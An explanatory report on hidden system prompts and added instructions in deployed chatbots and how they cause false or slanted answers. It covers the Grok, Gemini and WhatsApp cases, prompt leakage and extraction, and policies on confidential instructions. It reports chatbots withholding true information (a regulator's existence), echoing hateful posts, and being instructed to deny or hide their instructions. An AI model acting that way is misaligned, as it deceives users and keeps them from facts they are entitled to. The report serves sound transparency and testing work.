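| "Quick question, how do I…?" | 44% |
| "I'm learning the language and want to…" | 43% |

The rate was highest when the request sounded like settled, routine work and lowest when it sounded like a person asking a question. Requests that involved pressure from a boss or a deadline fell in between. The researchers warn that software that turns tickets into prompts may carry a higher risk than a chat window.

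The 21-point gap between the first template and the last two has a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34 points. Each request appeared in only one template, so some templates may have received harder requests. The templates ranked in the same order after the researchers adjusted for request type, but a firmer test would put every request into every template. The results also may not hold for the leading commercial models.

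In the same study, the choice of prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model explained 15%. The 34% measures differences between the 270 requests, including what they asked for, so it is not an estimate of the effect of templates. For example, models made up code for 94% of requests that named a nonexistent JavaScript package, but for only 14% of those that misspelled the name of a real one.

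A false assumption is also harder to catch when the question takes it for granted. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), Minerva-7B answered wrongly on 18 of 25 prompts like "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" When the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, the model was wrong on 3 of 25. This result comes from one small model, but Berenstein found a similar weakness in reasoning models.

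The user's tone also affects accuracy. In Phare's debunking test, 10 of the 17 models were significantly less likely to reject a false claim when the user sounded confident, with drops of up to 15%. Suppose a user asks, "I heard the guarantee covers water damage, is that right?" If a rewriter turns this into a question that assumes the damage is covered, it removes the user's doubt and the invitation to correct the claim.

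A model that resists one of these effects may still be susceptible to another. The three Claude models in Phare's original test did significantly worse with short-answer prompts, but the user's confidence had no significant effect on them. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern.

### Long prompts and long conversations

Even unrelated text can change a model's factual judgments. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) gave five models text on other subjects before asking them about wind energy claims. All five became more likely to accept false claims, although the text neither contained nor supported them. Average acceptance across the models rose by about 4 to 27 percentage points, depending on the claim.

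Acceptance of false claims rose by 14 points more than acceptance of true ones, so the models were not simply agreeing more with everything. However, they already accepted about 89% of the true claims, which left less room for an increase. For deployers, this means that a paragraph about the company's history or its delivery partners belongs in the accuracy test too.

Each new instruction also gives the model another chance to miss one. If a model followed each instruction 95% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would follow all the instructions in about 60% of replies if there were ten, and 36% if there were twenty. Real failures are probably not independent, because a difficult message may cause several at once. The calculation also counts all instructions equally, although missing "Do not guess" matters more than missing an instruction to greet the user.

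Long conversations raise a similar problem because the system prompt stays at the beginning while each exchange adds text after it. Laddha and colleagues found that some models favor later messages over earlier ones. Phare's hallucination questions are single messages, so its scores don't measure errors later in a conversation. A tester can ask the same question at the start of a chat and again after ten or twenty ordinary exchanges. If errors increase, the software could repeat the accuracy instruction next to the latest message, and the tester could check whether that helps.

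### Removing one instruction at a time

A deployer should first test the whole added text together. If the model makes too many errors, the deployer should then remove one instruction at a time and run the same messages again. Costello and colleagues similarly changed one feature at a time to find out why conversations with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs. Only an instruction to avoid facts and arguments substantially weakened the effect.

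Suppose Hollis Audio's prompt has four added instructions. The shop collects 400 customer messages. The help pages answer 200 of them, and the rest either ask about something the pages don't cover or contain a false assumption. The invented results are:

| Added text | Replies with a false statement | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| All four instructions | 60 | 10 |
| All four, run a second time | 63 | 9 |
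| Without "Reply in one sentence" | 32 | 11 |
| Without "Be warm and reassuring" | 52 | 10 |
| Without "You are a senior audio expert" | 59 | 10 |
| Without "Answer only from the help pages" | 96 | 3 |

The one-sentence limit is the most harmful instruction. Removing it cuts false replies by almost half, and the shop declines only one more question that it could have answered. The instruction to use only the help pages prevents 36 false replies, but it also leaves seven more customers without an answer to a question that the pages cover.

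The second run shows how much the results vary when nothing changes. For a better check, the shop can compare the replies message by message. Suppose that removing the length limit corrects 34 false replies and causes 6 new ones. If the change had no real effect, corrections and new errors would be about equally common, and the difference between them would rarely exceed twice the square root of their total:

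2 × √(34 + 6) ≈ 12.6

The actual difference is 28, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If removing the request for warmth corrects 15 replies and spoils 7, the difference is 8, which is below the limit of about 9.4, so the shop would need more messages to decide. If removing the expert role corrects 9 replies and spoils 8, there is no sign that the role affects accuracy, and the shop can keep or drop it for other reasons.

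Removing instructions one at a time can miss a problem that two of them both cause. If the prompt also said "Use no more than 20 words", deleting "Reply in one sentence" might change almost nothing, because the other limit would still apply. Instructions with the same purpose should therefore be removed together. The shop can also start with only the accuracy instruction and add the rest one by one.

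To still keep replies short, the shop could try "Reply in one sentence, and add a second if the customer has something wrong." It should test the new wording on messages it hasn't used before, because the version that did best on the first 400 may have done so partly by luck.

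## What goes wrong when users cannot see the additions

Hollis Audio, the invented shop, could trace its false replies to the one-sentence limit because it had the whole prompt and could remove one line at a time. A customer sees only the question and the answer. Hidden text can harm that customer, and everyone else who relies on the product, in five ways:

| Harm | How it comes about |
|---|---|
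| Misread cause | People blame their own wording or the model, and try to correct the wrong thing |
| Overridden request | A rule written for typical questions spoils the answer to an unusual one |
| Unannounced change | One edit alters every user's answers at once |
| Concealment | A model with orders not to mention the text evades questions about it or denies that it exists |
| Misleading tests | Outsiders test the model without the text, or with an old version of it |

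### Looking for the cause in the wrong place

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, started bringing up a "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about violence against white farmers, Newsday (2025) reported. There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organized killings of white farmers, as Czopek (2025) noted in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

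New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When users repeatedly told Grok that its answers were off topic, it apologized, then returned to the subject of South Africa. Their corrections didn't stop this because the cause was in the system prompt, which they couldn't edit and which shaped every new reply.

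Outsiders could only guess at the cause. Golbeck thought someone had hard-coded the answer, because chatbots' replies normally vary and Grok kept making nearly the same points. The investor Paul Graham thought it looked like a bug from a recent patch. The social scientist Zeynep Tufekci got a reply from Grok saying that someone had changed its prompt, along with what was supposedly the new text. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned against believing this text, since chatbots also hallucinate about themselves. xAI then confirmed that an employee had changed the prompt without authorization, to make Grok give "a specific response on a political topic".

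That July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Three explanations emerged within four days. xAI had published Grok's system prompt since the May incident, and journalists found a recent line in it telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the behavior appeared to stem from that update. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

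xAI gave the third explanation in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. A software update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Through "multiple ablations", which means removing parts of the prompt and running it again, xAI had found three harmful lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and another to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread.

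Only xAI could run this test, so outsiders have to trust its result. But according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, on July 15 xAI restored a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers, so it presumably didn't consider that line the main cause. If xAI is right, journalists who had read the published prompt blamed the wrong sentence, apparently because the harmful ones weren't in it. The harmful sentences were also about tone and engagement, so a deployer looking for factual errors might not think to check them.

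### When a general rule overrides a specific request

In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot for an image of "a 1943 German soldier". Econlib (2024) describes the four pictures it produced as showing a very young man, an Asian woman, a black man and a female medic. Google, which had launched the feature three weeks earlier, then stopped it from generating images of people.

When a user asked for a picture, Gemini added its own interpretation to the request and passed the result to a separate image model, Imagen 2, as Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) explains. A press report in the AI Incident Database concluded that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into requests. The evidence included a post by someone on X who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe how the system worked. Google had not confirmed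 the instructions, according to Tom's Guide.

Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He also wrote that the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. "Tuning" could mean extra training, added text or both, so his explanation doesn't show how much of the error came from added text.

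OpenAI started inserting such terms before Google did, in July 2022, without showing them to users, according to the same press report. In tests by Brookings, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E appeared to add a request for diversity when the user's prompt contained certain words.

The rule made sense for most requests. Someone who asks for a picture of football players has usually not decided what they should look like. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* argued that a chatbot often doesn't know who is using it, so a varied set of pictures is more likely to include what the user had in mind. The rule failed when a request implied something without stating it. If Gemini did insert terms, the image model received an explicit request for diversity, while only the date and the word "German" indicated what the soldiers should look like. A user who saw the inserted words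 could have asked Gemini to leave them out.

Raghavan also warned that Gemini would make more mistakes, because hallucinations are a known challenge for all language models. But Google attributed these pictures to a measure it had introduced on purpose. A user who sees a false picture can't tell whether the model made it up or followed a deployer's rule, and may underestimate the model's knowledge of history.

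WhatsApp wrote rules for its support chatbot that applied even when a user asked for the opposite. On October 8, 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, found the rules in the code of WhatsApp's help pages, where they never appeared on screen. Redact published the wording in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026). People can delete a WhatsApp account only in the app, on their main phone. For users who had lost the phone or the number, WhatsApp told the chatbot to explain that a deactivated account disappears after 30 days and an inactive one after 120, or 365 in the United States. It also told the chatbot not to send them to "any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority", suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually, or advise trying another phone with a working number.

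On another page, WhatsApp told the chatbot that once a user mentioned a lawyer or a court, it should not cite privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, "including when a user raises them directly". But WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe tells users that they have the right to complain to a regulator and names the Irish one, as The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) pointed out.

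WhatsApp told the magazine WIRED that the text was meant for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. The text disappeared from the pages between October 15 and 18. WhatsApp may not have withdrawn the instructions, because the chatbot could still receive them by another route. Redact read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers, so it isn't known whether the chatbot ever followed them.

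A WhatsApp spokesperson also said that the company wants its chatbots "not to offer legal advice". This is a fair reason to tell a model not to interpret the GDPR, which it might get wrong, but a poor reason to hide the existence of a regulator that WhatsApp mentions in its own policy. The ban on suggesting manual deletion is easier to defend, because it could stop the chatbot from inventing a service that WhatsApp doesn't offer. A single hidden note combined a plausible safeguard against hallucination with an order to withhold useful, true information. A locked-out user who got a polite answer about waiting periods would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

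### One edit reaches everyone

If Hollis Audio puts a mistake about returns in the system prompt, every customer gets it from the next message on, whereas misinforming one employee would leave the others giving the right answer. Deployers also change prompts often, because it is much faster and cheaper than retraining a model.

Grok's instructions changed at least five times in the first half of July 2025. xAI added the "politically incorrect" line over the first weekend. The software update brought back the old instructions on July 7, and xAI removed the new line on July 8. On July 11 xAI instructed Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and on July 15 it restored an earlier prompt. Grok's answer about the number of genders changed from "potentially infinite" on July 8 to two by July 11, when its answer described the earlier idea as "subjective fluff". A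 user who asked only once would not have known that the answer depended on the date.

The old instructions stayed in use for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok. In May, the unauthorized change went live at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on a Wednesday, and xAI explained it late the next day. People found both problems quickly because Grok answers in public and its replies were grotesque. Support chats are private, so no one can easily compare many customers' answers, and a smaller change might not look strange in any single chat.

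Suppose Hollis Audio's assistant recommends the shop's own brand in 30% of replies, and a new hidden line raises this to 45%. An outsider who asks *n* questions before the change and *n* after it can be fairly confident of the difference only if it exceeds twice its standard error:

0.15 > 2 × √[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / n]

This requires *n* to be at least 82. A customer who asks one question cannot notice the change, and an outsider who starts testing afterward cannot compare the new version with the old one.

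### Experiments on unnoticed bias

Even people who can see the text may not notice what it does. *LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied services that suggest or improve prompts. The researchers wrote 524 prompts on 88 subjects, including shopping advice and social topics such as the most influential US president. They measured how often four open models mentioned particular brands, parties, countries or people.

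Ordinary paraphrasing could change the answers a great deal. In one case, a model went from never mentioning a particular item to always mentioning it. The researchers then replaced only a few words with synonyms. Synonyms chosen to promote a target raised the chance of a mention by up to 78 percentage points, and those chosen to suppress a target lowered it by up to 98 points.

These are the largest effects, and the researchers had searched for wordings that would produce them. An honest rewriter would rarely cause such large changes by accident, but the paraphrasing result suggests that it could still unintentionally favor one brand over another. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

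In a separate experiment, people pretended to shop with the help of a chatbot. Half received the original prompts and half received altered ones. Participants couldn't tell the two apart, and the altered prompts didn't make them suspicious, but those who received altered prompts were more likely to notice the promoted brand in the replies. Users of a product that changes their question out of sight have even less information than these participants, who could see the prompt.

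The experiment with people covered only shopping, so it doesn't show whether readers would notice a slant in political answers. Lin and colleagues also counted mentions rather than false statements. A reply that recommends the shop's own headphones may be entirely true and so pass a hallucination test.

Third parties, as well as deployers, can add instructions that users don't see. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes "prompt adware", which is third-party text that makes an AI agent advertise a product.

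### Orders not to mention the text

Deployers sometimes tell a model to follow an instruction without mentioning it. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that Microsoft told its Bing chatbot to keep its internal name, Sydney, secret, but that users got the chatbot to reveal its instructions anyway.

Anthropic has added text to the end of users' messages. Some users got Claude to repeat a line that asked for an ethical answer without sexual content and ended "do not mention this constraint". Claude could have made up the wording, but several users reported the same line. Anthropic later acknowledged the general practice in the system prompt it published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In that prompt, Anthropic told Claude to expect reminders at the end of the user's message in long conversations, and said it might also send reminders when a classifier flagged a message.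 Anthropic listed the reminders by name, including one on ethics and one on intellectual property, but didn't print their text.

When Anthropic adds the text to the user's message, the model may also mistake it for the user's words. A user can imitate a reminder, too. Anthropic warned Claude about this in the same prompt and told it to be cautious with tagged text in the user's message.

An order of silence can turn an instruction about accuracy into a cause of false statements. Suppose Hollis Audio adds "Do not guess. Do not mention these instructions." A customer who has received three cautious replies asks, "Did the shop tell you to answer like this?" The model has three main options:

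| Reply | Does it obey the order? | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the shop told me not to guess." | No | Yes |
| "I can't discuss my instructions." | Only partly, since it reveals that there are some | Yes |
| "No, this is just how I answer." | Yes | No |

The only reply in the table that fully follows the instructions is false, and the shop caused this hallucination while trying to prevent hallucination. The shop would never find the problem by testing only questions about headphones, so it should also test questions about the assistant's instructions.

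The evidence that deployers have given such orders is stronger than the evidence that models have lied to follow them. A model trained to be honest may choose the second reply, and poorly protected instructions may leak, as Microsoft's did. Deployers have to measure how often models deny their instructions in their own products.

An instruction can also influence a model's answer without the answer mentioning it. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and had it display its reasoning. The reasoning included an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Without the displayed reasoning, the answer would have looked like the result of an unrestricted search. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had thought the change would help, and said that the company reversed it as soon as users pointed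 it out.

### Tests of a different product

The New York Times tested how much Grok's system prompt affected its political answers. The Decoder reports that journalists put 41 questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to the model through xAI's developer interface. They repeated the questions with system prompts xAI had used at different times. By July 11, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). xAI's instructions changed the answers, but not always in the direction its critics or supporters expected.

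Some of these changes affected whether Grok answered. The journalists asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it said that data and analysis associated the left with more violent incidents. A tester who measured Grok's caution in May would therefore have had the wrong figure for July.

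xAI also sold a version for businesses without the editorial instructions. On the same questions, it gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Someone who tested only the business version would have learned little about the Grok that people were using on X. The same applies to hallucination benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, for instance, runs its factual test with its own prompt, so its figures don't include the effect of whatever a shop or a social network adds.

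Even with the right system prompt, a tester may not be able to reproduce what users saw. The Times recreated old versions of Grok from their prompts, but by xAI's account, the July failure depended on instructions added in a software update and on earlier posts in the same thread. A test that asks single questions with the published prompt would probably have missed it. By April 2025, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suggested that xAI might be using other controls, such as further training. To measure what users get, a tester has to send questions through the product itself and record the date.

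### The case for leaving the text out of sight

Most hidden text is ordinary configuration. Saltman read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help center and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them, most of them harmless. WhatsApp used them to explain words that people mix up, point the chatbot to the right page and describe paid plans. In one block, it protected users by telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age. Apple's "Do not hallucinate" is the same kind of configuration. If a product displayed all such text with every answer, few people would read it, and the answer would be harder to find.

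This is a good argument against putting the whole prompt in the chat window, but a weaker one for keeping the text secret, because a few interested readers can help everyone else. One company found WhatsApp's notes, and a handful of users exposed Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump. But readers can't catch everything. The Verge reported Grok's "politically incorrect" line on July 7, 2025, the day before the worst posts.

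The average user's lack of interest also matters less when something has gone wrong. The Hollis Audio customer with the crackling headphones needs to see only the rewritten question, not the whole prompt, and would probably be glad to read that one line.

A rule described as ordinary can still override a user's request. Google's attempt to show a range of people was well meant and suited most users, but it failed on requests its designers hadn't considered. Users would have been the first to understand why if they could have seen the added words.

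The argument is strongest against the worry about sudden changes. A visible edit would reach everyone just as fast as a hidden one, and most users would ignore a notice about it. Hiding the edit mainly delays its discovery, and that delay matters most in private chats, where nobody else sees the answers.

A customer who would never open a system prompt can still ask whether the shop told the assistant what to say, and a false "no" misleads that customer as much as it would someone who reads system prompts. Testers do read them, and they need the text of the added instructions and the date on which it was in use. Without both, they can't tell whether a product's answers changed because of the model, the documents or a new instruction.

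## What to disclose, and how to control changes

Hollis Audio, the invented shop, can tell its customers about the text it adds without printing all of it beside every answer. It has five main options:

| Option | What the customer sees | What improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | Only the chat | Nothing | All the harms of hidden text |
| General notice | "This assistant follows instructions from Hollis Audio and may reword your question." | Customers know the shop's text may have caused an odd answer, and the assistant has no reason to deny having instructions | Customers can't tell which rule applied or whether it has changed |
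| Summary | "It answers only from our help pages and keeps replies short." | Customers can work around a rule that doesn't suit their question | The summary may omit a rule or go out of date, and testers lack the exact wording |
| Full text | A link to the exact wording, with dates and old versions | Testers can use the right text, and readers can spot changes | Most customers won't read it, and the rules still apply to unusual requests |
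| Full text and a switch | The same link, and a setting that turns rules off | Customers can remove a rule that spoils their answer | Most people will keep the default, and those who turn off an accuracy rule may get more false answers |

Users who see only a summary of a prompt have to trust whoever wrote it to be honest. WhatsApp could have summarized its hidden instructions as "our chatbot doesn't give legal advice" without revealing that they told the chatbot not to mention regulators.

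Even the full text doesn't show a customer the rewritten question, because the software writes a new one for each message. The shop has to display each rewritten question with the answer, for example as "We looked up: return period for headphones bought in March", with a button to correct it.

Switches also make testing harder. With four independent switches, the shop has 16 versions of its assistant to test. It could offer a single switch for rewriting and keep "Answer only from the help pages" on for everyone.

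### Reasons for keeping the text secret

Security is the most common reason for keeping system prompts secret. But *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, published by the software security nonprofit OWASP, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Attackers can work out many of the rules by sending messages and watching the replies. The page also links to public collections of leaked prompts.

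One of its examples is a bank whose system prompt mentions a $5,000 daily transaction limit. An attacker who learns the limit might try to get around it, but this can work only if the bank relies on the model to enforce it, instead of having its payment software reject larger transfers. The prompt also shouldn't contain passwords or access rights.

OWASP argues only that a product should stay safe if its prompt leaks, not that companies should publish their prompts. It lists the exposure of internal rules as a risk, and in one scenario an attacker reads a prompt's prohibitions and then writes a message to defeat them. Publishing the prompt would make that attack somewhat easier.

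OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, points out that a detailed policy against revealing hazardous information may itself contain that information. This is a good reason to withhold such a policy, but not to withhold an instruction like "Do not guess", which contains nothing hazardous.

Users may also exploit a rule once they know it. If Hollis Audio's prompt included "Offer a 10% voucher to anyone who complains twice", publishing it would lead many customers to complain twice just to get the voucher. The shop could withhold that line or have its staff handle vouchers instead. An accuracy instruction gives customers much less to exploit. At worst, someone who reads "Do not guess" will ask the assistant to guess anyway, as customers already do.

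A competitor could easily copy a published prompt, but it might not work on a different model, as Zong and colleagues found when they tested a plain "I don't know" instruction. The shop's collection of real messages and test results is worth more than the prompt's wording, and the shop can keep those private.

Hollis Audio can avoid clutter by putting its accuracy instructions behind a link, so it should publish them by default. If it withholds other lines, it can state what they are about, such as "We leave out two rules on fraud checks."

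### What AI companies publish

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude chat products in August 2024. The first release covered three models, with prompts dated July 12 of that year (Willison, 2024). The company promised to log later changes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior*. Some models now have several dated entries, so readers can compare versions.

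The published text is only part of what Claude receives. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* stated that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions. This gap is serious for anyone studying hallucination, because search changes which facts the model has. The published updates also don't apply to products that other companies build on Claude through Anthropic's developer interface, so those companies' customers learn nothing from them about the products they use.

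xAI put Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025, after the unauthorized edit that had Grok talking about South Africa. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* called this a first for a leading AI company, but Anthropic had done it nine months earlier. xAI's stated reason for not protecting the prompts was that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do.

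That July, Willison found that a prompt line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts had never appeared in the published prompt history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. An incomplete copy can be worse than none, because readers who trust it will rule out a missing line as the cause of a problem.

Other large companies disclosed less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found no published system prompts for OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's leading systems. Meta and DeepSeek let others download their models and write their own prompts, but didn't disclose the prompts used in their hosted services. Some of these companies may have changed their practice since the comparison was made in July 2025. *OpenAI Policies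 & Instructions*, an undated page from the University of California, San Francisco, gives security and misuse as reasons OpenAI doesn't publish its instructions.

A deployer may also be unable to see everything the model receives. OpenAI reserves the right to insert its own system messages when a developer's product calls its models, and acknowledges that the developer may not know about them. If Hollis Audio built its assistant on such a model, it could publish the instructions it adds, but it couldn't promise that the model received no others.

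### Confidential instructions and honest answers

A company that keeps its prompt private still has to decide how the model should answer users who ask about it. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has the model keep the exact wording of its instructions private by default, but allows it to share facts such as its capabilities and tools. The Spec compares the model to a customer service agent who uses a training manual but doesn't hand it to customers.

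In one example, a system message forbids the word "delve", and a user asks whether the model's instructions include that word. The model should reply, "Sorry, I can't help with that." OpenAI counts "No" as a violation because it is a lie, and "Yes" because it reveals the instruction. In another example, a developer forbids the word without marking the rule as confidential, and the user asks whether the model is allowed to use the word. The model should admit that it can't. Users can therefore learn what the model will and won't do, even if they can't read its instructions.

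The Model Spec also covers rules that override a user's request. If a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say it can't use miles and give the distance in kilometers. OpenAI says that giving only the kilometers would be misleading because the user wouldn't know about the conflict. This approach would prevent some of the harm from hidden rules without disclosing their text, but only if the model notices the conflict and mentions it. Laddha and colleagues found that the open models they tested rarely did.

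OpenAI makes an exception for instructions that someone has explicitly marked as confidential. For these, it ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. Giving a good answer
2. Refusing to answer
3. Misleading the user by leaving something out
4. Telling an outright lie
5. Revealing the confidential information

OpenAI would rather have a model lie, as a last resort, than leak its prompt. Refusing to answer can also reveal the prompt, because a user who guesses it word by word could treat each refusal as a sign of a correct guess. OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use.

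OpenAI also lets developers override the model's default honesty. In one example, a developer tells a bot called Fred to claim not to know whether it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI accepts the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred", but warns that developers who use the model to mislead people may break its usage policies.

Anthropic takes a stricter position in its constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values it wants the model to have. Under the January 2026 version, Claude may decline to share its system prompt or to name the model behind a product, but it should not actively deny being Claude. A developer could get Fred to change the subject but not to claim ignorance.

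Hollis Audio should avoid the word "confidential" in its prompt unless a leak would do more harm than a lie from the model. Even if the shop publishes the prompt on its website, the model may still treat the text as private. OpenAI encourages developers to mark which parts the model may share, so the shop could add, "If a customer asks, you may explain that we told you to answer only from our help pages."

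OpenAI replaced the 2025 Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says this value covers what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. But the comparison also covers the rule against lying, so developers should check the current wording before relying on the 2025 ranking.

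The comparison also found OpenAI's "red-line principles" unchanged. In the 2025 text, these include a commitment to be more transparent when OpenAI significantly changes how its own consumer products behave, for example through system messages. OpenAI encourages outside developers to do the same but doesn't require it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a related promise never to use system messages in products like ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Without the text of those messages, outsiders can judge only from the model's answers whether OpenAI keeps this promise.

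### What law and official guidance require

The Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 11, 2025) tells US federal agencies what to ask language model vendors to disclose. It carries out an executive order requiring that models be truthful and ideologically neutral. Truthfulness here includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which is also the aim of many added instructions.

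The memo has two levels of disclosure:

| Level | When it applies | What agencies request | Does it cover system prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Every purchase of a language model | A policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or system, guides for users, and a way to report bad outputs | No |
| Enhanced | When an agency decides it needs more | Details such as training steps, test results, content filters and changes by resellers | Yes |

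At the enhanced level, an agency can ask for system prompts, particularly those that affect how a model responds when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. An instruction such as "If you are unsure, say so" fits that description. Agencies can also ask resellers about prompts they have added to another company's model. The memo suggests that models used by the public may need this extra documentation.

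These disclosures go to the agency, so they don't give citizens who use a government chatbot the right to read its prompt. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own purchasing letter on the principles in May. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies have to amend only where practicable.

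The neutrality rule gives developers a reason to disclose. They may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompted the judgments or the judgments are "readily accessible to the end user". Disclosing a slant might therefore keep it from breaking the rule. The Office of Management and Budget doesn't define "readily accessible", so it's unclear whether a link to the system prompt would be enough.

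In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A notice such as "You are chatting with an AI assistant" would normally satisfy that duty. The article doesn't require companies to disclose the chatbot's instructions. Under the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers the most capable models, companies include the system prompt in a report to the EU's AI Office. That report is for regulators, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know why a shop's chatbot gave a strange answer.

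### A procedure for changing the text

A deployer needs a record of its added text even if it publishes none of it. The following procedure would suit a small company:

1. **Owner.** Name one person who is responsible for the text, and a second who must approve every change.
2. **Reason.** Record the problem that the change should solve, with examples of bad replies.
3. **Test.** Run the old and new versions on the same messages before release.
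4. **Log.** Record the exact wording and the time it went live.
5. **Way back.** Keep the previous version ready to restore.
6. **Notice.** Tell users when their answers will change noticeably.

Software should enforce the second approval so that no one can publish a prompt change alone. xAI had a review process for prompt changes in May 2025, but the employee who made the unauthorized edit got around it, Neowin reported.

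People outside the approving team should be able to suggest changes. OpenAI lets any employee comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. At Hollis Audio, the repair staff may be the first to hear that the assistant has sent people to the wrong page.

xAI published a useful example of a recorded reason in July 2025, which Willison quotes. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Elon Musk had said. xAI described both problems and their causes, and put details of the prompt changes on GitHub. An outsider could use this notice to check whether the fix worked, which a note reading "improved responses" wouldn't allow.

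Hollis Audio's log entry for its length instruction might look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 15, live from June 3 at 10:00, replacing version 14 |
| Responsible | Support manager; approved by the head of repairs |
| Reason | The assistant accepted customers' false assumptions about the guarantee |
| Old wording | "Reply in one sentence." |
| New wording | "Reply in one sentence, and add a second if the customer has something wrong." |
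| Test | 400 new messages: 31 false replies corrected and 8 introduced; answerable questions declined rose from 10 to 11 |
| Way back | Version 14, with the same model, help pages and search settings |
| Notice | A line above the chat for two weeks |

The difference between the number of corrected errors and the number of new ones is 23, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference above about 12.5. Even a small edit to the prompt needs a test like this, and so does a change of model. A new model also needs its own log entry, even if the prompt stays the same.

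The software should save the prompt's version number with every reply, so that the shop can find out which instructions were in use when a customer complains about one. It should also create the public copy from the live prompt, so that the copy won't fall out of date as xAI's did. If the shop withholds some lines, the software can leave a marker in their place.

Releasing a change to a few customers first can catch problems that the test missed. Suppose the shop has 2,000 chats a day and gives the new version to 5% of them. If a fault affects 3% of chats, the chance that it appears at least once among the first 100 is

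1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This helps only if someone reads those 100 chats, because a polite, wrong answer rarely sets off an alarm.

If something goes wrong, the owner should be able to restore the previous version immediately and complete the log afterward. Restoring the old wording may not bring back the old behavior if the model or search settings have also changed, so the shop should save the whole setup and test it on a few known messages after restoring it. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the shop needs a different fallback, such as sending customers to its staff.

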